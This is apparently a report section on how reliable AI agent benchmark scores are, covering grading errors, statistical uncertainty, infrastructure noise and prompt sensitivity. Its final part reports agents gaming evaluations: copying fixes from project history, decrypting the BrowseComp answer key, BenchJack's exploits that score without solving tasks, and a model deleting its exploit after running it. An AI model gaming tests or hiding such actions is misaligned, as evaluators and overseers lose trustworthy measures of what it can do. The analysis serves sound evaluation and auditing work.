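In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro that counted misgraded trials rather than broken tasks. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random and ran ten models on each task three times, for a total of 900 trials. A language model then judged whether each patch had solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

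Both figures must be shares of all the trials, although this wording suggests that 8.5% is a share of the wrong solutions and 24% a share of the correct ones. The same article puts the overall share of wrong verdicts at about a third, which is the sum of the two figures. If they were shares of the wrong and the correct solutions, the overall error rate would lie somewhere between them. Datacurve gives rounded figures of 8% false positives and 25% false negatives on its website, without saying there what they are percentages of.

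If the agents passed half of the 900 trials, then subtracting the false passes (8.5% of all trials) and adding the false fails (24%) would make 65.5% of the patches correct. The tests would then have rejected 37% of the correct patches (24 out of every 65.5) and accepted 25% of the wrong ones (8.5 out of every 34.5). Both error rates are much higher than the published figures, which are percentages of all trials.

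Datacurve had an interest in that result because it sells training data and publishes DeepSWE, a rival benchmark. Its audit found error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. The audit also relied on a model for the final judgement, and the model may be wrong when it disagrees with the tests. Shi (2026), presenting the findings for Datacurve in *DeepSWE*, said the benchmark had fewer false positives and negatives than Pro, but according to the notes published with the talk, the company's later technical report describes only disagreement between the tests and the model. Datacurve did publish its data and the agents' full records, so others can check the findings.

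| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tasks with overly strict tests | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or dropped for any reason | 66% |
| Datacurve | Trials on which the tests and a model judge disagreed | About 33% |

Datacurve's finding that a third of trials were misgraded is worse than OpenAI's 30%, which is a share of tasks, because a flawed test doesn't misgrade every patch. If each task had the same number of trials, at least a third of Datacurve's tasks, and probably many more, had tests that could produce a wrong verdict. Aggarwal and Hu's figure is less certain for Pro than for Verified because they had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure their method's false-positive rate there.

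### Wrong patches that pass

Estimates of how many wrong patches pass on SWE-bench have grown as researchers have looked harder. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches on Verified were wrong, and an earlier manual check of 251 patches from one agent on SWE-bench, which found that 12.75% were wrong. Zhu and colleagues give an example from code that fits a curve to data points. The only test for missing data covers points missing both coordinates, and a wrong patch from an IBM agent passed it.

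*SWE-ABS* (2026) deliberately looks for such gaps. It first writes tests for the code that a fix affects but the existing tests never run. Then it generates plausible but wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests to reject them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions to Verified, and all 30 submissions changed rank. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports overturning a larger share of passing patches, 26.8%. Its auditor writes new tests for each passing patch, and counts a test against the patch only if the developer's fix passes it and the patch doesn't.

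The last figure may be too high, for the same reason that the original tests are too strict. Two correct fixes can behave differently in a case that the issue leaves open, so a correct patch can fail a test just because it differs from the developer's fix. *SWE-ABS* tries to avoid this by keeping the developer's arbitrary choices out of its new tests.

A single task can also have tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient. A test file may require a specific name for one function and never check what another function does. Making all the tests stricter or looser would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. A project's maintainers may refuse to merge even a correct patch.

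### Graders that punished good work

Grading rules written specifically for a benchmark can also be unfair. CORE-Bench has its own grading rules for tasks in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the difference to grading bugs, ambiguous tasks and a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which the model acts).

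In December 2025, the benchmark's own team separated these causes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing their standard scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading and tasks raised it to 95%. The change of scaffold therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the rise, 36 of 53 points. However, the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold.

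The grading fault came from a sensible allowance for scientific code whose results can vary from run to run. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the grader accepted only that number. An agent that answered 96.12 failed because the key had 96.124991 followed by more digits. Other tasks allowed several readings, but the grader accepted only one. After checking the model's answers by hand, the team overruled the grader on eight tasks. They removed a ninth because it needed data from a web address that no longer worked.

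When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%, and hardly any got far enough to run into these faults. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has since introduced a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1. The correction matters for comparing models, because a score that includes hand-checked answers for one model is not directly comparable with the automatic scores of the others.

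According to Anthropic's guide, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a grading fault in its benchmark of how long a task agents can complete. Several tasks told the agent to improve a result until it reached a stated score, but the grader passed only results above that score. Agents that stopped at the target, as instructed, failed, while those that ignored it and kept going could pass. The guide adds that the fault penalised Claude models for following instructions. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the guide doesn't say how many tasks were affected or by how much the scores changed.

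Anthropic recommends two checks that would catch many of these faults. The first is to write a working solution for every task and confirm that it passes. The second is to inspect any task that a strong model never passes in, say, a hundred attempts, because the task is probably broken. Neither would have caught the fault in pylint-4551, where the developer's fix passes and so does the occasional agent that picks the right name. To catch that kind of fault, someone has to run the tests on a second, different correct solution.

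### Correcting a score for grading errors

If auditors know how often a grader errs in each direction, they can estimate what the score would have been without the errors. The opening section expressed a reported score in terms of the share of tasks that an agent really completes. Turned round, the same equation gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

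As before, the false-pass rate is a share of the *wrong* solutions and the false-fail rate a share of the *correct* ones.

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its trials, and an audit finds that the grader has a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-fail rate of 10%. The agent's true success rate is (0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.55 / 0.85, or about 65%. Out of 1,000 trials, it would get about 647 right and 353 wrong. The grader would accept about 582 of the right solutions and 18 of the wrong ones, for a total of 600 passes, or 60%.

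The formula gives a wrong answer if the rates have the wrong denominators. With Datacurve's 8.5% and 24% and an observed rate of 50%, it returns 61.5%, but the direct count above gave 65.5%. Most published figures for wrong patches on SWE-bench have a similar problem, because they are shares of the patches that passed rather than of all wrong patches.

The formula also assumes that the auditors' verdicts are right and that they checked a random sample of both passes and failures. OpenAI's audit of Verified can't be used to estimate either rate because it covered only problems that o3 found hard. Small audits also give imprecise estimates. If the 10% came from 10 rejections among 100 correct solutions, the real false-fail rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17%, and the invented agent's true rate from about 61% to 71%.

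Auditors can apply the same correction to their own counts. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 23.4% of Verified. On the test cases, it wrongly flagged 4% of sound tasks and missed 11% of overly strict ones. The corrected share is (0.234 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04 − 0.11), or about 23%, so the two errors almost cancel out. However, the test cases were clear-cut, and the method may do worse on borderline tasks.

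The assumption most likely to fail is that the error rates are the same for every system. Suppose a second agent passes 93% of its trials on the invented benchmark. The formula gives it a true rate of 103.5%, which is impossible. A grader that rejects a tenth of all correct solutions can't pass much more than 90% of any agent's work, so the false-fail rate must be lower for this agent than for the ones in the audit. This agent may be better at guessing what developers would do, or their fixes may have been in its training data, in which case it could reproduce names and messages that don't appear in the issues.

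## Repeated runs: how much of a score is chance

Even when a benchmark's answer keys and tests are perfect, an agent that attempts it twice will rarely get exactly the same score, because language models choose their words partly at random. The score also depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, how they worded the prompts, and how much memory the machines had. Running more trials averages out the model's randomness, but it can't make up for an unlucky choice of tasks. Adding tasks doesn't help if every trial uses the same badly worded prompt or runs on a machine that is short of memory.

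### The error bar on one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by the Anthropic researcher Evan Miller, sets out the standard method. Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar tasks. The goal is to learn what share of the whole pool the model would solve, and the score on n tasks is an estimate of that share. If the score is p, its standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to fall from the true share, is:

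√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 3.5 points, so the true share could plausibly be between 76.5% and 83.5%. On a 50-task evaluation like the online shop's, the same score would have a margin of 11 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

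The formula is unreliable for small evaluations and for scores near 100%. If an agent passes all 50 tasks, the formula gives an error of zero, even though an imperfect agent can easily pass 50 in a row. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to find better methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 tasks. Arawjo warns against intervals from the bootstrap, a popular technique that estimates the error by resampling the observed results.

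The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often untrue. The 2,500 mathematics questions in the benchmark MGSM are 250 questions, each written in ten languages. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correct standard error was nearly twice what the formula gives for MGSM and three times what it gives for DROP. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 software projects, so its scores may also be less certain than the formula suggests.

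### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose a second model solves 83% of the same 500 tasks. The simplest way to compare the two models is to combine their standard errors, √(1.79² + 1.68²), which gives a standard error of 2.45 points for the gap between them. Dividing the 3-point gap by this error gives a z-score of 1.2. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when two models are equally good.

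This calculation ignores the fact that both models took the same test. If the tasks happened to be easy, both scores went up, and the gap between them may have hardly changed. A paired comparison takes account of this by looking at the tasks on which the models disagree. If one model alone solves b tasks, the other alone solves c, and the gap is d, the standard error of the gap is:

√(((b + c)/n − d²)/n)

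The same two scores can then be weak or strong evidence, depending on how often the models disagree:

| Solved only by the 80% model | Solved only by the 83% model | Standard error of the gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 83 | 2.5 points | 1.2 |
| 30 | 45 | 1.7 points | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.2 points | 2.6 |

The first row shows what we would expect if the two models' successes on each task were independent, and it gives the same result as the simple calculation. In practice, the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so their results usually look more like the second row, where the evidence is stronger but still not statistically significant.

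A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell which row applies, which is a good reason for benchmarks to publish results task by task. Without those results, a reader can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the simple standard error of one model's score. For two models near 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so a gap needs to be about 3.5 points to be significant. The six-point rise in the best SWE-bench Verified score before OpenAI's audit was well above that threshold, but a one-point step along the way would have been below it.

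### More trials or more tasks

If a model attempts each of n tasks K times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is:

(task variance + trial variance/K)/n

Task variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task. Trial variance measures how unpredictable its results are on a given task. If a model always solves the same 80% of tasks and never the others, the trial variance is zero and repeating the trials adds no information. If it has an 80% chance of solving each task, the task variance is zero, and ten trials on each task are as informative as one trial on ten times as many tasks.

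Most models fall between these extremes. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of success across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes the trial variance twice the task variance. Running each task twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More trials can never cut it by more than two-thirds, and only adding tasks can reduce the rest.

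An average score doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs of the same question and how much they vary between questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* gives the example of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. The models were more consistent when a table question was repeated, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Repeating trials would therefore help more with the logic questions, and adding questions would help more with the tables.

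Miller also gives a formula for planning an evaluation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% significance level, with K trials per task for each model, the number of tasks must be about:

7.85 × (task variance of the gap + sum of the models' trial variances/K)/d²

Suppose the gap is 3 points, both models have the spread of difficulty in Miller's example, and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting it takes about 3,600 tasks with one trial per task, about 1,000 with ten trials, and about 730 even with unlimited trials. (Miller gives 969 for unlimited trials, using a task variance of 1/9 for the gap, but the stated assumptions give 1/12.) NAAIMES advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against their budget when choosing the number of items and trials. Many agent benchmarks are far too small to detect such a gap. Terminal-Bench, which tests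 agents on command-line tasks, has fewer than 100 tasks.

Repeated trials are most useful for comparing similar models. Wang found that trial noise is usually larger than task noise in paired comparisons, because most of the differences in task difficulty cancel out. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, task noise on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of trial noise. Averaging over five checkpoints (saved versions) of each model raised the z-score from 1.7 to 3.5.

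This matters less to someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark. NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the success rate on those fixed tasks, from "generalized accuracy", the rate on the wider pool of similar ones. Its analysis of 22 models found pairs that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people want to know about the wider pool, but the statistics for it assume that benchmark makers draw tasks at random, which they don't. If they favour tasks that are easy to grade, the benchmark may be unrepresentative, and the error bar won't reflect that.

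### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score changes from run to run under the same settings. They tested three models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials.

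The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview, for instance, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in one scaffold. Such ranges tend to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the variation. Its median was 1.5 points. With that much variation, a developer who ran an agent ten times and published only the best run would overstate its ability by about 2.3 points on average.

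Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. At that setting a model should always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the choice. In two such runs on a task from the web framework Django, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then planned to "search" for the relevant code in one run and to "check" it in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put the fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

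Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can also change the ability being measured, and Miller advises against it. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, nine runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement. For the same chance, a one-point improvement takes 36 runs and a five-point improvement takes two. That many runs is enough to show that one agent is better on the same 500 tasks, but may not be enough to show that it is better at fixing software in general, because the calculation leaves out the error from the choice of tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's makers for leaving this error out of their confidence intervals.

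The error from the choice of tasks can be larger than the error from variation between runs. For DeepSWE-preview's 31.4%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The run-to-run standard deviation was 1.0 point, and since variances add, the choice of tasks accounts for about √(2.1² − 1.0²), or 1.8 points. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a 37-question benchmark that compares models with people, variation between runs also added less uncertainty than the small sample of questions. The small sample of people added about as much as the questions did. The best estimate placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but with all three sources of error included, the 95% lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile.

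The three models in the SWE-bench study all averaged about 64% or lower, and stronger agents should vary less from run to run. If an agent averages 95% on 500 tasks and the trials are independent, the standard deviation between runs can't be much above 1 point. However, the gaps between agents near the top are also smaller.

An agent's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary a lot. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of a GPT-4 agent on a smaller version of SWE-bench all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs with identical starting conditions. This inconsistency adds noise to model rankings, but it is also worth measuring because it affects people who use the agent.

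### Prompt wording

Small changes to a question can also change a score. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typos, stray quotation marks or extra spaces, or by having a model paraphrase the text. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful changes to words or spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

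These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. The losses of 6.5 and 9.3 points come from the worst change in a group rather than a typical one. The researchers also ran each version only once, so some of the changes in score and ranking may be run-to-run variation. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to wording.

Sometimes the grader causes scores to vary between prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when the grader compared the probabilities the model gave each answer option. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, but it fell to 0.5 points when another model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead. Rankings of four open-weight models also became more consistent,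 with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Changing the prompt had mostly changed how many correct answers were marked wrong. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable scores without a model judge.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions, and paraphrasing also made little difference to most models in *Brittlebench*, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. Most of the large losses came from damaged text. An evaluator who wants to rank models on clean questions can therefore remove much of the problem with a better grader, but if real users make typos, the evaluation should include some.

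Adding tasks doesn't remove the error that comes from using the same prompt or the same model judge throughout. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the usual confidence interval keeps narrowing as tasks are added while this error stays the same size, so the interval misses the true value more often. Averaging over several prompts and judges reduces the error. In a safety test with 141 items, using three of each instead of one cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Most of that benefit probably came from the extra judges, because disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44% of the variance, compared with about 4% for prompt wording.

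### When the machine changes the score

Agents install software, run programs and test their work, so they can fail because the computer runs out of memory. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how much memory and processing power to use for each task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on a Google cloud cluster, the scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the cluster.

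Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) traces the mismatch to how the cluster enforced the resource recommendations. Each trial ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's resources. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit above which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

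Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The main results were:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount (strict) | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | About +6 points (p < 0.01) |

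Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score hardly changed because most of the agents that had crashed were not heading toward a correct solution.

Beyond that level, the tasks became easier. Errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must have come from agents succeeding with methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages or running tests that use a lot of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing standard data science tools. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need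 much less memory, so the limit affects which model looks better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Giving agents five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic saw the same pattern in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this.

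Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount would do this, though the right multiple will vary by benchmark. Anthropic also advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

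Even with matching setups, a 3-point gap on such a small benchmark is not convincing. If a model scores 60% on 100 tasks with one trial each, the standard error is 4.9 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models would then need to differ by almost 10 points for the difference to be significant.

### How many evaluations report uncertainty

Few benchmark papers report any of these errors. Arawjo cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 papers reported any statistics. Messing checked six widely used benchmarks and found that MMLU, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI accounted for none of the sources of variation in the comparison. AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and AILuminate reported the error due to the choice of items, but none of the six measured the effect of prompt wording or temperature. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives a 95% interval for each score because leaderboards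 typically omit uncertainty.

The evidence on how often model releases report confidence intervals comes from examples rather than a count. In 2024, Miller called the report on Meta's Llama 3 models a notable exception because it included them. Its intervals were probably too narrow for reading tests, where many questions share a passage, and too wide for some other tests.

### Precise but wrong

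A score can be stable and still be wrong. Suppose a grader's mistakes lower an agent's expected score from 83% to 80%. With 500 tasks, the 95% confidence interval includes the correct 83% only about 61% of the time. With 5,000 tasks it almost never does, because the interval narrows around 80%. Repeated failures can be just as misleading. GPT-5 failed a hundred times at each of ten FrontierMath problems, but the answer keys may be wrong.

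Model judges can also produce statistically significant differences that don't exist. Arawjo describes a real judge that did this even though its agreement with human graders counted as "substantial" by the usual standard. In Arawjo's simulations, with several common measures of agreement, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a judge with little random error can make even a small bias look significant. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of the same outputs, using their grades to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting both the score and its confidence interval.

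A model may also score high with little variation between runs because it takes the same shortcut every time, such as editing the status of Dana's order instead of cancelling the order.

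## Adversarial audits and transcripts: scoring without doing the task

Repeated runs don't expose shortcuts. Researchers find them through adversarial audits and by reading the transcripts of ordinary trials.

A model may score well without doing the task because the wording of a question gives away the answer, or because the model memorised the answer in training. An agent may find the answer in a file or on a web page during the test, and a grader may accept empty or wrong work. A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, which inflates the result even if no version took a shortcut.

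### Clues in the question

The easiest way to find clues is to remove something the task should require and see whether models still pass. MMMU is a benchmark of college-level questions about images, but models could answer some of them from the text alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that MMMU-Pro, the successor to MMMU, removed those questions. MMMU-Pro also offers ten answer options instead of four, which lowers the expected score for blind guessing from 25% to 10%.

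A model may answer a question correctly without the image because the text contains a hint or because it has memorized the question. The filter removes both kinds of question, but only those that the models used for filtering could answer without the image. A stronger model may be able to use hints that those models missed.

### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues applied the same idea to agents by testing how a trivial one would score. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are requests that the agent should turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that only sends empty replies passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. In the retail part, doing nothing scores 6%.

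The refusal tasks are worth keeping, because a real airline needs an agent that can say no. But a single overall score hides the difference between refusing and acting. An agent that scores 60% may have passed every refusal task and only about a third of the others, or 60% of each. If the benchmark reported the two groups separately, the empty agent would score 100% on the refusal tasks and zero on the rest.

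Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The worst was SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. An agent could score 100% on it without completing any of the jobs, because the benchmark left its tests within the agent's reach. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, overstated performance by 1.4 to 5.2 points. One of its faults was that its model judge accepted empty replies to some questions.

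In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, the grader for one type of attack checked for a sign of the attack instead of its effect. This inflated scores by 32.5 points until the grader was fixed. Such an error makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which might lead developers to add unnecessary safeguards.

Some faults lowered scores instead. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and 13 of its 46 web browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

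These figures measure different things. The 100% on SWE-Lancer is the score a cheating agent could get, and published scores may not involve any cheating. Zhu and colleagues found the 31-point overestimate in KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, by re-examining programs that an AI system had produced. Wrong programs had passed because the benchmark's tests were too loose.

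### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Checking benchmarks by hand is slow, and new ones appear every month. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through an audit. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks, then searches for eight classes of flaw drawn from past incidents. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks.

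The program must run the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. Otherwise, an auditor could edit the final score, which would prove nothing about the benchmark.

The ten benchmarks contain about 8,600 tasks in programming, web browsing, computer use and similar work. BenchJack found 219 flaws and scored almost perfectly on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, whose tasks vary more, it scored below 90%. The table lists the eight classes of flaw and the number of benchmarks in which each was a major flaw. Four benchmarks had two major flaws.

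| Class of flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
| The grader runs code or data that the agent supplies | 2 |
| The grader compares text too loosely | 1 |
| The scoring rules have gaps | 1 |
| Text in an answer can sway a model judge | 0 |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | 0 |

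The total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how exposed a benchmark is, because most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Dozens of single-task flaws hardly change what a cheating agent could score, but one fault in how the grader and the agent are kept apart can expose the whole benchmark. An auditor who examined the tasks one by one might miss that fault.

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that wrong solutions can pass. OpenAI reported that the audit found the opposite problem, tests that reject correct solutions. The citation error doesn't affect BenchJack's own results, which come from programs the researchers ran.

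Those results show what is possible under conditions that favour the attacker. BenchJack reads the benchmark's code, including the grader, and is told to score without solving anything. An ordinary agent is told to complete a task and may never look at how the harness works. Even if BenchJack scores 100% on a benchmark, you can't tell from the audit how many of the points on its leaderboard were earned.

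### What agents did in recorded trials

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe three steps by which a shortcut inflates a score. The benchmark must put the shortcut within reach, the agent must use it, and the grader must give credit for the result. If an agent opens a file of answers but the file doesn't influence its work, the score is still sound. If it copies the answers but gets no credit, it tried to cheat but didn't inflate its score. A score can also mislead when the agent isn't trying to cheat, as when a grader passes an empty reply.

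When all three steps occur, the researchers measure the damage by comparing two scores on the same task:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

An agent that would have solved the task without the shortcut has a G of zero, however improper its method. To find G, someone has to rerun the task with the shortcut closed or reliably estimate what the agent would have scored without it.

Shao and colleagues used a model to judge 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks, and checked its verdicts against the recorded actions, submissions and grades. They found shortcuts, and evidence that agents had exploited them, in 67.0% of Frontier Science transcripts and 66.7% of AutoLab tasks. Where they could compare scores, the shortcuts had inflated them by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is full marks. They could make this comparison in only some cases, so the range doesn't give the average inflation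 across the 15 benchmarks.

One AutoLab task is to produce an efficient sorting procedure. The agent received full marks for submitting the best design, which is already public, and showed no sign of having searched for one itself. At work, an engineer would be praised for saving time this way. The score is good evidence that the agent can supply a known design, but not that it can discover a new one, so whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

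Copying a fix for a bug is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues describe the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers, worth about 20 points, by copying the developers' fixes from the projects' saved history. Without copying, it would have scored about 61% if it could solve none of those tasks itself, and between 61% and 81.4% if it could solve some of them.

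SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), links to recorded runs in which agents found existing fixes in a project's history or online. CAIS hid the history from the agent and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to find fixes. With these changes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, and GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. The setups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that copied fixes had raised these two published scores much.

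The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in two of its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. DeepSWE takes its tasks from private code, so agents can't look up the fixes as easily and models are less likely to have seen them in training.

Web research tests are especially exposed to this kind of shortcut, because the agent needs the web and the answers may be there too. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that agents answer by searching. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp, and got the answers from the key.

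This behaviour is alarming, but it had little effect on the score. Anthropic improved its method for detecting unintended solutions and found 11 more in the results of a team of Opus 4.6 agents. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. When Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model answered only five of its 11 flagged questions correctly, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. These reruns measure what G is meant to capture, but they cover only the cases that Anthropic detected, all of which its earlier method had missed.

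In July 2026, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, drew wider attention to what AI agents can access.

Shortcuts may not show up in transcripts either. Wang and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model deleted its exploit after running it. They also cite several studies that found automated detectors of such behaviour unreliable. A transcript that shows no shortcut is therefore weaker evidence than one in which the agent plainly copies the answer.

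### Memorised answers

A model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to look for it, so its transcript may contain nothing suspicious. OpenAI therefore tested directly whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks and fixes are all public. It used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task.

GPT-5 had the task's description, the developers' fix and the tests. Over 15 turns, it tried different prompts to get the other model to reveal details that GPT-5 hadn't told it. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

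All three models recalled some tasks or fixes. Given a short piece of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix exactly, including a condition about missing passwords that the description didn't mention. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced details of the description and the corrected pattern for checking usernames. Opus named the right file and function for another task and quoted a code comment word for word.

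The Opus example is weaker evidence than the other two. Opus quoted several lines that the fix for that task deleted. Those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, and an agent gets that code with the task anyway. The quotation proves that Opus had seen the project, but not that it had memorised the solution.

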